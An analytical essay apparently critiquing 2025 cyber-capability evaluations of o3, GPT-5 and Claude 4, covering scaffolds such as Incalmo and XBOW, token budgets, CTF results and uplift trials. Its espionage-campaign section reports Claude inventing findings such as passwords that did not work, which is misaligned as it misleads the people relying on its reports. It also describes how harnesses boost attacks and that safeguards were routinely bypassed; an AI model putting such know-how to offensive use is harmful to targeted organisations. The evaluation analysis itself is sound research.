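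OpenAI made a similar distinction with GPT-5. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High in that area. For hacking, it concluded that GPT-5 didn't meet the High threshold.

A test that is small or poorly elicits a model's abilities makes it easier to release the model without extra safeguards if evaluators have to demonstrate danger, but is a reason for caution if they have to rule danger out.

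OpenAI later moved towards the stricter standard for hacking too. Late in 2025, it began planning as though each new model could reach High capability, and in August 2026 it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in a new model. If OpenAI had asked in April 2025 whether it could rule out High capability in o3, the four failed hard challenges would have been weak evidence, and the argument would have rested mostly on the 30 failed runs on the retailer's network.

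## How much scaffolding and computing budget change the results

OpenAI warned that its results for o3, and later for GPT-5, were a lower bound. It wrote in the GPT-5 system card, as quoted by de Moor and Ziegler, that better scaffolding or elicitation "could substantially increase observed performance". AISI also acknowledges that its trends report may underestimate what models can do.

How much a weak setup matters depends on how far it lowered the results. Irregular's verdict would still hold if a better setup had let o3 solve one more medium challenge, but OpenAI's would be in doubt if it had let o3 get through the online retailer's network without help. As Stein-Perlman complained, the companies published too little to show how much a better setup would have helped. Experiments by other groups now give a rough idea, though most used different models or tasks.

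### What the developers disclosed

OpenAI mostly lists what it used in its work on o3: custom training, scaffolding, prompting, helpful-only versions, and 16 attempts per CTF. For Claude 4, Anthropic similarly reports that the attack machine had standard tools such as Metasploit (a library of ready-made exploits) and Ghidra (a program for analysing compiled software), that each model got 30 attempts per challenge, and that it watched for refusals.

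These lists rule out some simple explanations for a failure, such as a missing tool or a refusal. But judging how far the scores fall short of what the models can do requires knowing how much they rose while the developers were improving the setup. If the last week of work added nothing, the scores are probably close to the models' limit, but if it added ten points, another week might have added more.

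It's also unclear what access Irregular had, including which version of o3 it scored. Anthropic's summary of the Claude 4 tests names the firm as a partner but doesn't describe its access. If Irregular had only the finished model, it could have improved the prompts and tools, but it couldn't have retrained the model to hack better or stop refusing.

### Two weeks of work on a scaffold

In the best-controlled experiment on scaffolds, AISI compared its previous best scaffold with an improved one, using the same leading model and limiting every attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Over two weeks of concentrated work on the improved scaffold, AISI changed the tool that runs the model's commands, added material such as known attack patterns to the prompt, and reorganised the agent to handle long tasks better.

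With the new scaffold, the average success rate on a single attempt rose by nearly 10 percentage points. To succeed 25% of the time, it needed only about 13% of the tokens that a non-optimised scaffold used, so an attacker who pays by the token would pay roughly an eighth as much for the same result.

AISI doesn't name the model that gained ten points, so readers can't assume that o3 or Claude 4 would gain as much. It's also unclear whether AISI measured the gain on the same tasks it used to tune the scaffold. The text of the trends report gives the gain for the "development set", while the chart caption describes a separate set of development tasks. If the tasks were the same, some of the gain might not carry over to new ones.

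On the other hand, the baseline was already AISI's best scaffold, and two weeks isn't long. A criminal group or an intelligence agency could keep going for months.

AISI's data on software engineering covers a longer period. It compares success rates on SWE-bench, a public set of programming tasks, for the strongest model in a simple scaffold and the best agent at the time. The difference peaked in late 2024, when scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, even the newest model in a simple scaffold didn't match the best agent built on the previous generation of models.

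The gap has narrowed since then. AISI can't tell whether scaffolds matter less for newer models, whether the benchmark has become too easy to show a difference, or whether scaffold developers need time to catch up with each new model. If scaffolds affected hacking much as they affected programming, a good scaffold in 2024 improved results more than a new generation of models did.

### What more tokens buy

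AISI deliberately sets a low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, because without it the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The limit is suitable for plotting a trend but not for estimating the most a model can do. On its cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects performance would probably keep improving beyond that, especially for recent models.

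When a run fails at its token limit, the limit isn't necessarily the cause. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an unnamed model that reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed runs on Cybench. Doubling the limit to 5 million had almost no effect on its success rate, and the paper concludes that the model was simply verbose on these tasks.

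AISI found that about 8% of its tasks were solved only when it raised the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens.

| Increase in token budget | Tested on | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 5 million | one unnamed model, Cybench | almost none |
| 10 to 50 million | AISI's hacking tasks | about 8% more tasks solved |
| 2.5 to 50 million | the best models of mid-2026, AISI's hacking tasks | 80% time horizon rises from about 2 to 14 hours |

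The first two results are compatible if performance grows with the logarithm of the budget. AISI found this pattern on its ranges. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, performance rose log-linearly with computing budget, and AISI saw no plateau. As a formula,

S(T) = a + b × log₁₀ T,

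where S is the score, T is the number of tokens, and a and b depend on the model and the tasks. Every tenfold increase in tokens adds the same amount, b, so each further gain costs ten times as much as the one before.

A fivefold increase then adds about 0.70b and a doubling only about 0.30b. If the fivefold increase solves another 8% of tasks, a doubling should solve about

8% × 0.30/0.70 ≈ 3.4%.

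On Cybench, that's one or two of the 40 challenges, which is easy to miss in a noisy test. This reconciles the results only roughly, because the models and tasks differed. The log-linear pattern also describes the models as a group, so a single model can still get stuck, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on "The Last Ones".

The third result in the table is much larger. Going from 2 to 14 hours takes 2.8 doublings. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, that much progress would take about 13 months. A budget 20 times as large was therefore worth roughly a year of better models. (The 14 hours is an extrapolation, because AISI's longest task takes an expert only 12.)

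A low token limit can also make progress look slower than it is. The news site The Decoder reports from AISI's data that the time horizon doubled every 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million tokens, but every 40 to 50 days with 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues explain that newer models usually get more out of a large budget, so a fixed low budget misses more of their ability with each generation. Low-budget scores therefore understate what the 2025 models could do, but probably by less than they do for the 2026 models.

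Results also depend on how a tester uses the tokens. McFadyen and colleagues gave models 10 to 1,000 times the usual token budget for each benchmark, compressed the conversation when it grew too long, and let the models submit any number of answers. None of these changes helped on every task, and different tasks benefited from different ways of using the tokens.

This affects how to interpret the 30 attempts that Anthropic gave Claude 4. Suppose a challenge takes at least 10 million tokens of work, and each attempt is limited to 1 million. All 30 attempts would fail after using up to 30 million tokens in total, while a single attempt with a 30-million-token limit might succeed. Repeated attempts help most when success depends on a lucky first idea, and much less when the model has to build on what it has already found, as it does inside a network.

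A developer could publish much of this information at almost no cost. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) takes completed runs and checks which would still have succeeded on a lower budget. On Cybench, success rose with both tokens and money spent. But on a benchmark of defensive security work, the agents that spent the most weren't always the best, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the top score with about a tenth of the tokens that the DeepSeek models used. Extra spending can improve a model's results without making it better than a rival that spends less. The method can't show what a run would have achieved with a larger budget than the tester used.

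### GPT-5 inside XBOW's platform

XBOW's test of GPT-5 produced much more dramatic results. The company's penetration-testing platform supports a model in three ways. It provides tools designed for language models, which have difficulty operating the browsers and other programs that human testers use. It runs a team of agents that specialise in different kinds of vulnerability. It also has a central coordinator that picks the most promising leads and tracks what the agents have learned about the target.

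The previous best engine for this platform was a mix of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models. De Moor and Ziegler replaced it with GPT-5:

| Measure | Sonnet/Gemini mix | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal benchmark passed | 55% | 79% |
| Median steps to build an exploit | 24 | 17 |
| False alarms, file-reading flaws | 18% | 0% |
| Share of the other engine's finds made in one run | 23% | 70% |

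XBOW also tried both versions on live systems listed on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite hackers to look for flaws. It demonstrated the older version at a security conference and repeated the run with GPT-5 a week later. The GPT-5 version broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same short time.

The last row of the table suggests an even bigger difference. If both percentages describe the same overlap between two single runs, GPT-5 found about three times as many vulnerabilities as the mix (0.70/0.23 ≈ 3.0). But XBOW doesn't say whether it pooled several runs to make either list, so this ratio could be too high.

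The title of the post promises "hidden hacking power", as if the platform had doubled what GPT-5 could do. The test can't show that. To measure the effect of the platform, XBOW would have needed GPT-5's score on the same benchmark with and without it. The 24 points between 55% and 79% are the difference between two engines inside the same platform:

| | Simple setup | XBOW's platform |
|---|---|---|
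| GPT-5 | about level with o3 (OpenAI's tests) | 79% |
| o3 | about level with GPT-5 (OpenAI's tests) | no score published |
| Sonnet/Gemini mix | no score published | 55% |

The two columns come from different challenges, so they can't be subtracted from each other either.

The test suggests that a scaffold can change how models rank. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 was no better than o3. On XBOW's platform, GPT-5 clearly beat the best engine the company had used before, while de Moor and Ziegler write that they "didn't get much joy out of o3". If that means o3 did worse than the earlier engine, GPT-5 and o3 performed about equally in one setup and very differently in the other. In that case, OpenAI's finding that the two were comparable may have been correct for its own scaffold but misleading about what an attacker using a different one would gain from GPT-5.

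De Moor and Ziegler offer a plausible explanation for why GPT-5 fits the platform so well, though they say it's too early to be sure. Searching a website for flaws requires a lot of exploration, and early reasoning models tended to think too much before they looked. An agent using DeepSeek R1 once spent many minutes reasoning its way to the conclusion that a vulnerability existed before it sent a single request. It then wrote an elaborate exploit in which every address on the site was wrong. GPT-5 was better at gathering information first, and it could write long, correct sequences of commands in a single step.

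Irregular gave GPT-5 up to 50 turns per challenge. That should be enough for most single flaws, since XBOW's agents took a median of 17 steps to build an exploit, although they had a coordinator that helped direct them to promising leads. The limit was probably more of a problem in Irregular's network challenges, where an attacker has to find and use several weaknesses in a row.

XBOW sells the platform, so it benefits from the claim that a model needs one, and outsiders can't check a score on its internal benchmark. The live targets are better evidence because XBOW didn't design them. But a count of targets is a poor measure of how serious the flaws were, and XBOW acknowledges that its checker sometimes accepted invalid findings from GPT-5 for one type of web flaw.

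A penetration tester who mostly works by hand disagrees with this overall picture. The tester's blog post, *GPT-5 is not a good web application tester in 2025*, draws on their own experiments and a review of vendors' claims, and concludes that people are still ahead of AI at testing web applications. That's compatible with XBOW's numbers, since XBOW compared two engines with each other and didn't compare its platform with a person. One tester's experiments are weak evidence about what a specialised team could build.

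### Incalmo, a harness that carries out the attack

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct comparison. It describes the design of the harness that Anthropic used to test Claude Opus 4 on its three largest networks, and tests models with and without that harness. Most of the team is at Carnegie Mellon University, and Lucas is at Anthropic.

Anthropic compares Incalmo to a translator. The model chooses a general action, such as scanning a network, moving to another machine or copying data out, and ordinary software turns it into working commands. Other parts of the harness record what the model has discovered and suggest possible routes to a target. The model can look this information up instead of searching thousands of lines of old output.

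Singer and colleagues built 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 five attempts at every network, each limited to 75 minutes, and counted a network as a success if the model reached at least one valuable machine or data set. With Incalmo, Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks, and on 28 of them all five attempts worked. With the best of the other setups, a command line and a prompt written with a domain expert, it succeeded on three. The successful attacks with Incalmo took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

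This is the largest scaffold effect in any of these experiments, and the test used the same model and networks with both setups. Much of the skill came from the harness, so the result doesn't show that Sonnet 4 had enormous hacking skill that the simpler setup failed to bring out.

Singer and colleagues removed parts of Incalmo to find out which ones mattered. They tried this with ten models on ten of the networks:

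- Without the general actions, the models had to choose among 19 low-level ones, such as reading a file. No model succeeded on any network.
- Without direct access to the records and suggested routes, the models succeeded on one to five fewer networks.

In another test, a language model carried out every action in place of the ordinary software, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed on all three networks. When a language model replaced only one component, Claude Sonnet 3.5 could succeed on all three, depending on which component was replaced.

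The choice of model mattered less than the harness. With the full Incalmo harness, each of the ten models, including some small and older ones, succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks. In a simulation of the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax, Claude Haiku 3.5 with Incalmo extracted all the data from every database, while Sonnet 4, a larger and later model, obtained a single file without Incalmo.

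These results are also relevant to whether better software could have stopped o3 from losing track of its own discoveries. In the Incalmo experiments, better notes helped somewhat, but ready-made actions took the models from almost always failing to often succeeding. Without the harness, 47% to 90% of the models' commands were irrelevant to a successful attack, and the models often got the relevant ones wrong. It isn't certain that this applies to o3, because Singer and colleagues couldn't test o3 or GPT-5. A safeguard in OpenAI's public interface prevented those models from carrying out attacks.

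For Opus 4, the only published result is Anthropic's statement that it did "generally" better than Sonnet 3.7 on all three networks. Sonnet 3.7 was one of the ten models in the Incalmo paper, so it succeeded on at least six of the ten networks there. My guess is that Opus 4 probably obtained something valuable on at least one of Anthropic's three networks, but the networks, the version of the harness and the definition of success may all have differed between the two tests. For Sonnet 4, the best available figure is 37 out of 40.

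The networks were easier to attack than real ones because they had no active defenders and every attack relied on known vulnerabilities. Anthropic adds that some of Incalmo's tools were built for these scenarios, so an attacker would have to add new ones to threaten real networks.

Anthropic later tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on networks developed with Carnegie Mellon. The news site CyberScoop reported that the company found the model consistently outperformed Sonnet 4 but still had "a critical gap" in its ability to run whole operations mostly by itself.

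### GPT-5 in live competitions

GPT-5 also did well with almost no scaffold. Palisade Research entered it in three live hacking competitions (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025, *GPT-5 at CTFs*). The organisers had written new challenges for each event, so the model couldn't have seen the solutions in its training data.

| Competition | GPT-5's rank | Teams | Share of teams beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
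| ASIS CTF qualifiers | 25th | 368 | 93% |
| CorCTF | 49th | 474 | 90% |
| snakeCTF qualifiers | 43rd | 518 | 92% |

ASIS is one of the year's highest-rated competitions, and GPT-5 finished between the teams then ranked third and seventh in the world. It was in the top three for about a third of the event.

The human help was modest. The researchers either pasted each challenge into ChatGPT with a short prompt or used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. When a solution didn't work, they showed the model the error message, and it corrected the mistake in one attempt. They describe no hints on solving the challenges. Still, a person chose the competition, moved files back and forth and noticed failures. An automated harness could do most of this, but GPT-5 had human help that it didn't have in Irregular's tests.

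Reworr and colleagues analyse three of the harder challenges in detail. In one, the model had 19 signed messages and the source code of the program that had signed them, and had to recover the secret key. Only 32 of 368 teams managed this. GPT-5 Pro took 35 minutes and two requests, while the median time for the human teams was almost six hours. This comparison overstates the model's speed advantage, because each team's clock started when the organisers published the challenge and included any time the team spent on other problems or asleep.

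The claim that GPT-5 beat "93% of humans" refers only to active teams, meaning those that had solved at least one challenge. The model solved ten challenges across the three competitions, and two of the three challenges it's best known for solving were in cryptography. The times come from GPT-5 Pro, whereas OpenAI compared o3 with gpt-5-thinking.

Nevertheless, the result suggests that GPT-5 could handle more than easy material. When OpenAI released the model in August, it had solved none of Irregular's four hard challenges. Within weeks, it solved new challenges that more than nine in ten competing teams had failed. Perhaps Irregular's hard challenges were harder than these, or required skills other than mathematics and code analysis. The Pro version's extra thinking time and the error messages may also have helped. The competitions and Irregular's suite had no challenges in common, so the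 cause of the difference remains unknown.

Reworr and colleagues write that AI systems still needed scaffolding and human guidance to combine single exploits into a complete campaign. Irregular and OpenAI had reached similar conclusions.

### Could attackers have done the same?

One defence of the 2025 verdicts is that few attackers had anything like XBOW's platform. A test meant to predict harm should reflect what real attackers can do with a model, and most of them may be unable to match a score that takes a team of specialists to achieve. This argument has some merit, since XBOW drew on security, engineering and AI experts to build its tools, and AISI's two weeks of work relied on in-house specialists.

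But the defence works much better for some kinds of elicitation than for others. A larger token budget requires only money. Getting the competition results took a chat window and the patience to copy error messages. Incalmo took real expertise to build, but Singer and colleagues published the code, so others don't have to rebuild it. An attacker would still have to adapt it to real targets, which would stop many beginners but not a state with a few good engineers, the kind of attacker Anthropic worried about most in its ASL-4 definition.

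Safeguards are a better reason to think that attackers would get less out of the models than a determined tester would. OpenAI's safeguards kept Singer and colleagues from testing o3 or GPT-5. However, AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, using prompts that work across many kinds of harmful request. Safeguards are also evidence only about what people can get from a model, not about what it is able to do.

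At least one attacker has built such a scaffold. Anthropic has described an operation in which attackers connected Claude Code, its programming agent, to a framework that split complicated attacks into smaller tasks. The attackers mostly used standard open-source tools.

The defence also assumes that attackers have to build a new scaffold for each model. XBOW already had its platform when OpenAI released GPT-5, so it only had to swap in the new model. It published its results on 15 August 2025, eight days after the date on Irregular's account of the model. Anyone with a good scaffold for an older model could do the same. These people are the best placed to use a new model for serious attacks, and a test in a simple scaffold can't show what they gain on the day it is released.

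## Whether test scores predict help to real attackers

CTFs and ranges measure what a model can do alone, which isn't the same as the uplift it gives an attacker. If Y is how well a person does at a task, then

uplift = average Y with the model − average Y without it,

with the same kind of people and the same task on both sides. A model can score well alone and add little, because the attacker could already do those tasks. It can also fail every hard task and still add a lot.

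### A model that solves nothing can halve the work

Suppose an expert needs 20 hours for a hard task. The numbers here are invented.

| Part of the work | Expert alone | Expert with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading code and documentation | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Writing and debugging small programs | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| Trying routine ideas | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Checking the model's output | none | 1 hour |
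| Finding the one difficult idea | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Total | 20 hours | 10 hours |

The model never finds the difficult idea, so it scores zero on the task when working alone, but the expert using it still finishes in half the time.

If the difficult idea instead takes 16 of the 20 hours, and the model speeds up the other 4 hours by the same factor as before (about 2.7, from 16 hours to 6), the total falls only to 17.5 hours. The model scores zero in both cases, so its score doesn't show which case applies. A beginner who would never find the idea fails the task with or without the model.

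The same is true of an attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attack has four stages, and the attacker succeeds at three of them 90% of the time and at the fourth 10% of the time. The whole attack works about 7% of the time. A model that guarantees success at the three easier stages raises this only to 10%, while a model that raises the success rate at the fourth stage to 30% raises it to about 22%. To predict uplift from a test, evaluators need to know which stage holds a given attacker back, and that stage differs between a beginner and an intelligence agency.

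### What measuring uplift takes

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the term "human uplift studies" for randomised controlled trials and similar studies that measure how access to AI changes human performance. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be keener or more skilled. The comparison group also needs the tools people would have without the model, such as a search engine, or the measured effect will include help that was already available.

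None of the hacking assessments of o3, GPT-5 or Claude 4 published in 2025 compared people working with the model to people working without it. Anthropic's Claude 4 system card includes an uplift trial, but it was about acquiring biological weapons. For hacking, the card gives rough times that a person would need without Claude for challenges of each difficulty, but nobody timed people working with Claude.

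OpenAI's runs with hints on its cyber ranges measured how much a person's plan helps the model, not how much the model helps the person. In August 2025, OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking solved none of the ranges unaided but occasionally solved two of the easier ones when given a rough plan. Someone able to write that plan could therefore do better with GPT-5 than you would expect from its unaided score, though perhaps they could have carried out the whole attack just as quickly without it.

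Without a trial, evaluators can try to estimate uplift from test scores with a risk model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) breaks attacks into steps and estimates the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI. It then uses benchmark results, including Cybench scores, to estimate how much AI changes each step. The mapping from scores to these changes comes from a Delphi study, a structured way of collecting experts' estimates. This is more transparent than an unexplained verdict because critics can dispute individual steps, but the link between scores and uplift is still expert opinion.

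### The RAND trial

The best direct evidence is a randomised controlled trial that RAND ran for AISI, designed with less-skilled attackers in mind. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in May 2026, 13 months after o3's release. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants worked on three end-to-end attack chains. Half had access to AI models, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

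| | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in completion rate, easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed-up among those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |

The estimated uplift in completing whole chains was generally not statistically significant, and neither was the speed-up. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI.

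A non-significant result doesn't rule out uplift, though. Suppose half the participants were novices, split evenly between the two conditions. Each group would have about 39 people, and the 95% margin of error on the difference between them would be around 17 to 22 points, depending on how many novices finish without AI. A measured gain of 18 points would then be compatible with a true gain anywhere from almost zero to 35 points. The harder chains can't narrow this range, because almost nobody finishes them and any difference between the groups would therefore be small.

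Novices gained the most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on. If that's right, the 2025 models may mainly have helped more people get started, and a test of the hardest challenges would miss that effect.

Safeguards also hindered some participants. Half of those with AI access ran into refusals, and 40% of that half (about a fifth of everyone with AI access) needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured what people could get from the models as sold, unlike OpenAI's tests with helpful-only versions.

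A larger limitation is that the participants used the models as chatbots. In a June 2026 follow-up, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The participants had been given up to eight hours. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person only had to step in when a process hung.

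RAND concludes that abilities out of reach for non-experts in 2025 are now widely available. But the follow-up changed both the models and the way people used them. Claude Code already existed in 2025, and RAND hasn't published results for the older models running as agents on these challenges. So a novice who used an agent instead of a chat window in 2025 may have been able to get some of the help that the trial didn't find.

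The follow-up also shows that a high solo score predicts uplift for novices. Once an agent can finish a task alone, anyone who can install and start it can finish the task too, and for a novice the whole result is uplift. A low solo score is much less informative, particularly about people who can supply what the model lacks.

### Other comparisons with people

In the second, smaller controlled study, *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues had 38 novices make 101 attempts at eight tasks, with either code written by mid-2025 language models or only the internet. Participants with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and did better on seven of the eight tasks.

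A second analysis, which treats each task as a separate small experiment, is less conclusive. It estimates a 59% chance that a random participant with the code does better than a random participant without it. The interval runs from 46% to 72%, which includes 50%, the value that would mean no difference. Che and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to having only eight tasks, which is plausible.

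They also found that weaker participants benefited most. Among people who did tasks in both settings, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this could be regression to the mean, since people who do badly once often do better the next time. But the estimated gain in the RAND trial was also larger for novices than for technical participants.

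Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that in a hacking competition called NeuroGrid, about 73% of 120 teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. Teams chose whether to use AI rather than being randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in skill or effort from the start.

News reports disagree about which teams benefited from AI. According to Help Net Security, the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes large gains for experienced groups and weaker outcomes for less-skilled ones. A team's rank partly depends on how much AI helped it, so rank is a poor measure of the team's own skill.

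A trial in biology shows why benchmark scores may not predict how much a model helps people. Language models do well on written biology tests, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* found that they made no significant difference for 153 novices doing laboratory work. Of the novices with a language model, 5.2% completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The gap between test scores and practical help may be smaller in hacking, because an agent can do the work itself on a computer.

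### Where the tests were easier than real attacks

Nearly every challenge given to these models contained a deliberately planted flaw, so a solution existed. A real attacker might spend a week on a system that has no usable flaw.

A much stronger model did far worse on real products than on self-contained challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the 2026 OpenAI model solved all 22 of the firm's medium and hard self-contained challenges at least once. On real, current products with no planted flaws, it solved 19 of 197, or about 10%. These products kept their normal defences, and the model had no directions on where to look.

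The gap between 100% and 10% shows that success with planted flaws is a poor predictor of success against well-maintained products. The 10% is still worrying because it includes previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and in several phones. Many attackers don't need unknown flaws, since they can use known ones that a victim hasn't fixed.

The ranges made the attacker's job easier in other ways. OpenAI's retailer scenario starts the attacker inside the network, and the server that holds the administrator's password requires no login. AISI's range also starts the attacker inside the network, and it has no defenders or defensive tools.

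Irregular tested evasion in separate challenges, but avoiding detection while carrying out a long attack is presumably harder than doing either alone. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 56% on evasion, the weakest of its three skills, and above 90% on the other two. A range without monitoring therefore doesn't test a skill that was still unreliable in 2026.

### Where real attackers have it easier

Evaluators give a model a fixed list of challenges and count how many it solves, but attackers can pick their targets. If an attack works on only 5% of companies, an attacker who tries 30 of them has about a 79% chance of at least one success, by the same arithmetic as pass@30, even though a 5% score would look like a failure on a test. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns of a similar imbalance in costs, in which protecting everything with the best AI may become too expensive for defenders while attackers can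 still afford to use it on one part.

Attackers can also keep retrying wherever failed attempts go unnoticed. But the most important difference is that a human attacker can supply judgement. In tests without a person, o3 ignored useful discoveries and GPT-5 sometimes found the right path without taking it. Someone watching could often correct these failures with a sentence. In December 2025, Irregular described the models of the time as strong at tactics, such as writing commands and interpreting logs, but weak at maintaining a strategy over a long attack. Many people with moderate skills have roughly the opposite problem, because they know what they want to do next but are slow at doing it.

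When a model is tested without human help, its weaknesses lower its score even if a human operator could make up for them. A model that loses track of its task after 20 steps fails the cyber range, even if an operator could have got it to the end by correcting it three times. Irregular's verdicts on o3 and GPT-5 relied on this kind of failure, so they may have underestimated how much the models would help a competent operator.

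Whether the tests overstate or understate a model's help to attackers depends on the attack. For attacks on a specific, well-defended target, they probably overstate it, because the tests have no defenders and use planted flaws. A model that fails the tests would probably do even worse against such a target, which supports the claims about catastrophic harm. For ordinary crime against whichever companies are easiest to break into, the tests probably understate the help.

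### Which attackers the verdicts covered

The 2025 verdicts named different attackers, and the trials covered only some of them:

| Attacker | Verdicts that covered them | Controlled evidence on hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | Claude 4, for catastrophic harm only | Two trials, with small or uncertain gains |
| Moderately skilled operators | o3 and GPT-5 | Perhaps RAND's technical participants |
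| Experts | Claude 4, for catastrophic harm only | None |
| States | Claude 4, for catastrophic harm only | None |

The "perhaps" is there because Irregular didn't define "moderately skilled operator". RAND's technical group included people with some security background, but the trial was about attackers less skilled than expert researchers. Irregular didn't name a type of attacker on its own pages about o3 and GPT-5, so those pages aren't in the table.

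For Claude 4, the table's second column comes from the threats Anthropic considered: low-level groups, elite attackers working at greater scale, and states with few resources. Anthropic gave one verdict for all three, but its comments on individual tests show that the same score can mean different things for novices and experts. On the network challenges, it wrote that frequent success over many attempts may not help novices, who need the model to do everything, but that a model that explores and tests hypotheses by itself "could meaningfully augment expert capabilities".

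Irregular reported this sort of behaviour from Opus 4, though on a web challenge. If Anthropic's reasoning is right, experts may have gained more from Claude 4 than novices did, whereas the trials suggest the opposite for chatbots and ready-made code. Both can be true, because experts already know the basics that novices learn from chatbots, and an unreliable agent is most useful to someone who can tell when it has gone wrong.

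### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a real operation against which the assessments can be checked. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions".

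According to Anthropic, Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work independently, from scouting networks to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords inside a network, and the final choice of what to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

Those few minutes contained most of the judgement. The percentage also seems to leave out the work of building the framework around Claude. That framework kept track of progress across each attack, which models had struggled to do in the tests. Anthropic bases the figure on the pace, volume and pattern of activity, so it measures how much of the work Claude did but not how much Claude contributed to the attacks' success.

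Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside experts doubted parts of Anthropic's account. Information Age's *World's first large-scale cyberattack executed by AI* quotes Jonathan Allon of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who called it a "bog standard attack" of a kind his team sees every day. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security firm Phobos Group, also had doubts and wanted to see logs. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models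 regulated out of existence.

Allon's objection is compatible with Anthropic's account, in which the attackers used mostly standard tools. AI can still help attackers a lot if it lets far fewer people carry out an ordinary attack. LeCun's charge is about motives and doesn't show that any particular fact is wrong. The request for logs is the most serious objection, because only Anthropic could see how Claude was used. A columnist for SC Media noted that disclosures like this usually come with statements from governments or victims and analysis by independent researchers. Without them, outsiders can't check the 80% to 90% figure.

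Even if every detail is accurate, the campaign doesn't show how much Claude helped the attackers, because nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the group would have broken into without it, or how long that would have taken. The group was also well resourced and professionally run, so the case is weak evidence for Anthropic's suggestion that less experienced groups could now do the same.

The campaign doesn't contradict the verdicts on o3 and GPT-5, which concerned other models and moderately skilled operators. It is more relevant to the verdict on Claude 4, because its date makes a Claude 4 model likely, though Anthropic doesn't name the version. The handful of intrusions is serious for the victims, but Anthropic reported no catastrophic damage, so its May verdict still holds as worded.

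The assessment is harder to reconcile with the definitions behind it. In May, Anthropic's working definition of ASL-3 for hacking included letting elite attackers operate at greater scale, possibly with an expert-built harness. A state group that used a custom framework to attack several organisations at once comes close to that description. Anthropic had thought that the danger from states would most likely come from expert skill in the advanced stages of an attack, such as finding new kinds of flaws, but in this group's campaign it came mostly from coordinating ordinary tools.

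Irregular had described o3's help to a moderately skilled operator as limited, but in December it wrote that the campaign showed how a model can "significantly increase the effectiveness and throughput of a skilled intrusion team". Both statements can be true, because a model could help a skilled team more than it helps a moderately skilled person. The 2025 tests couldn't have shown how much it helps a skilled team, because no published assessment compared a skilled team attacking a practice network with the model to a similar team attacking it without the model.

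## Who controlled the tests and what was published

OpenAI and Anthropic chose which outsiders could test o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4 before release, and they published most of the scores themselves. The scores may still be right, but readers have to take a lot on trust, and how much depends on the evaluator.

### Who asked for the tests

Irregular writes that OpenAI asked it to evaluate GPT-5. Its joint assessments with Anthropic go back to Claude 3. Irregular's 2026 post *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls AI companies "customers", which suggests that they pay for the testing. None of the published accounts of the o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4 tests gives the price or contract terms, or explains whether the developer could change or withhold Irregular's findings.

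Irregular gets its work from a handful of AI companies, so it has a reason not to upset them. It also has a reason to be accurate, because a badly wrong assessment of a famous model would damage its reputation. Nothing published suggests that Irregular softened a finding, but its customers do affect when it publishes. In 2026, after models in its tests had attacked real systems, Irregular waited to publish its report until its customers had commented publicly, "out of respect for their respective processes".

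Government institutes don't sell tests, but they still need the developer to give them access to a model before release. OpenAI gave the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) early access to o3 and o4-mini for cyber and biological tests. The UK institute got access for cyber, chemical, biological and autonomy tests, and received an early version of the safeguards.

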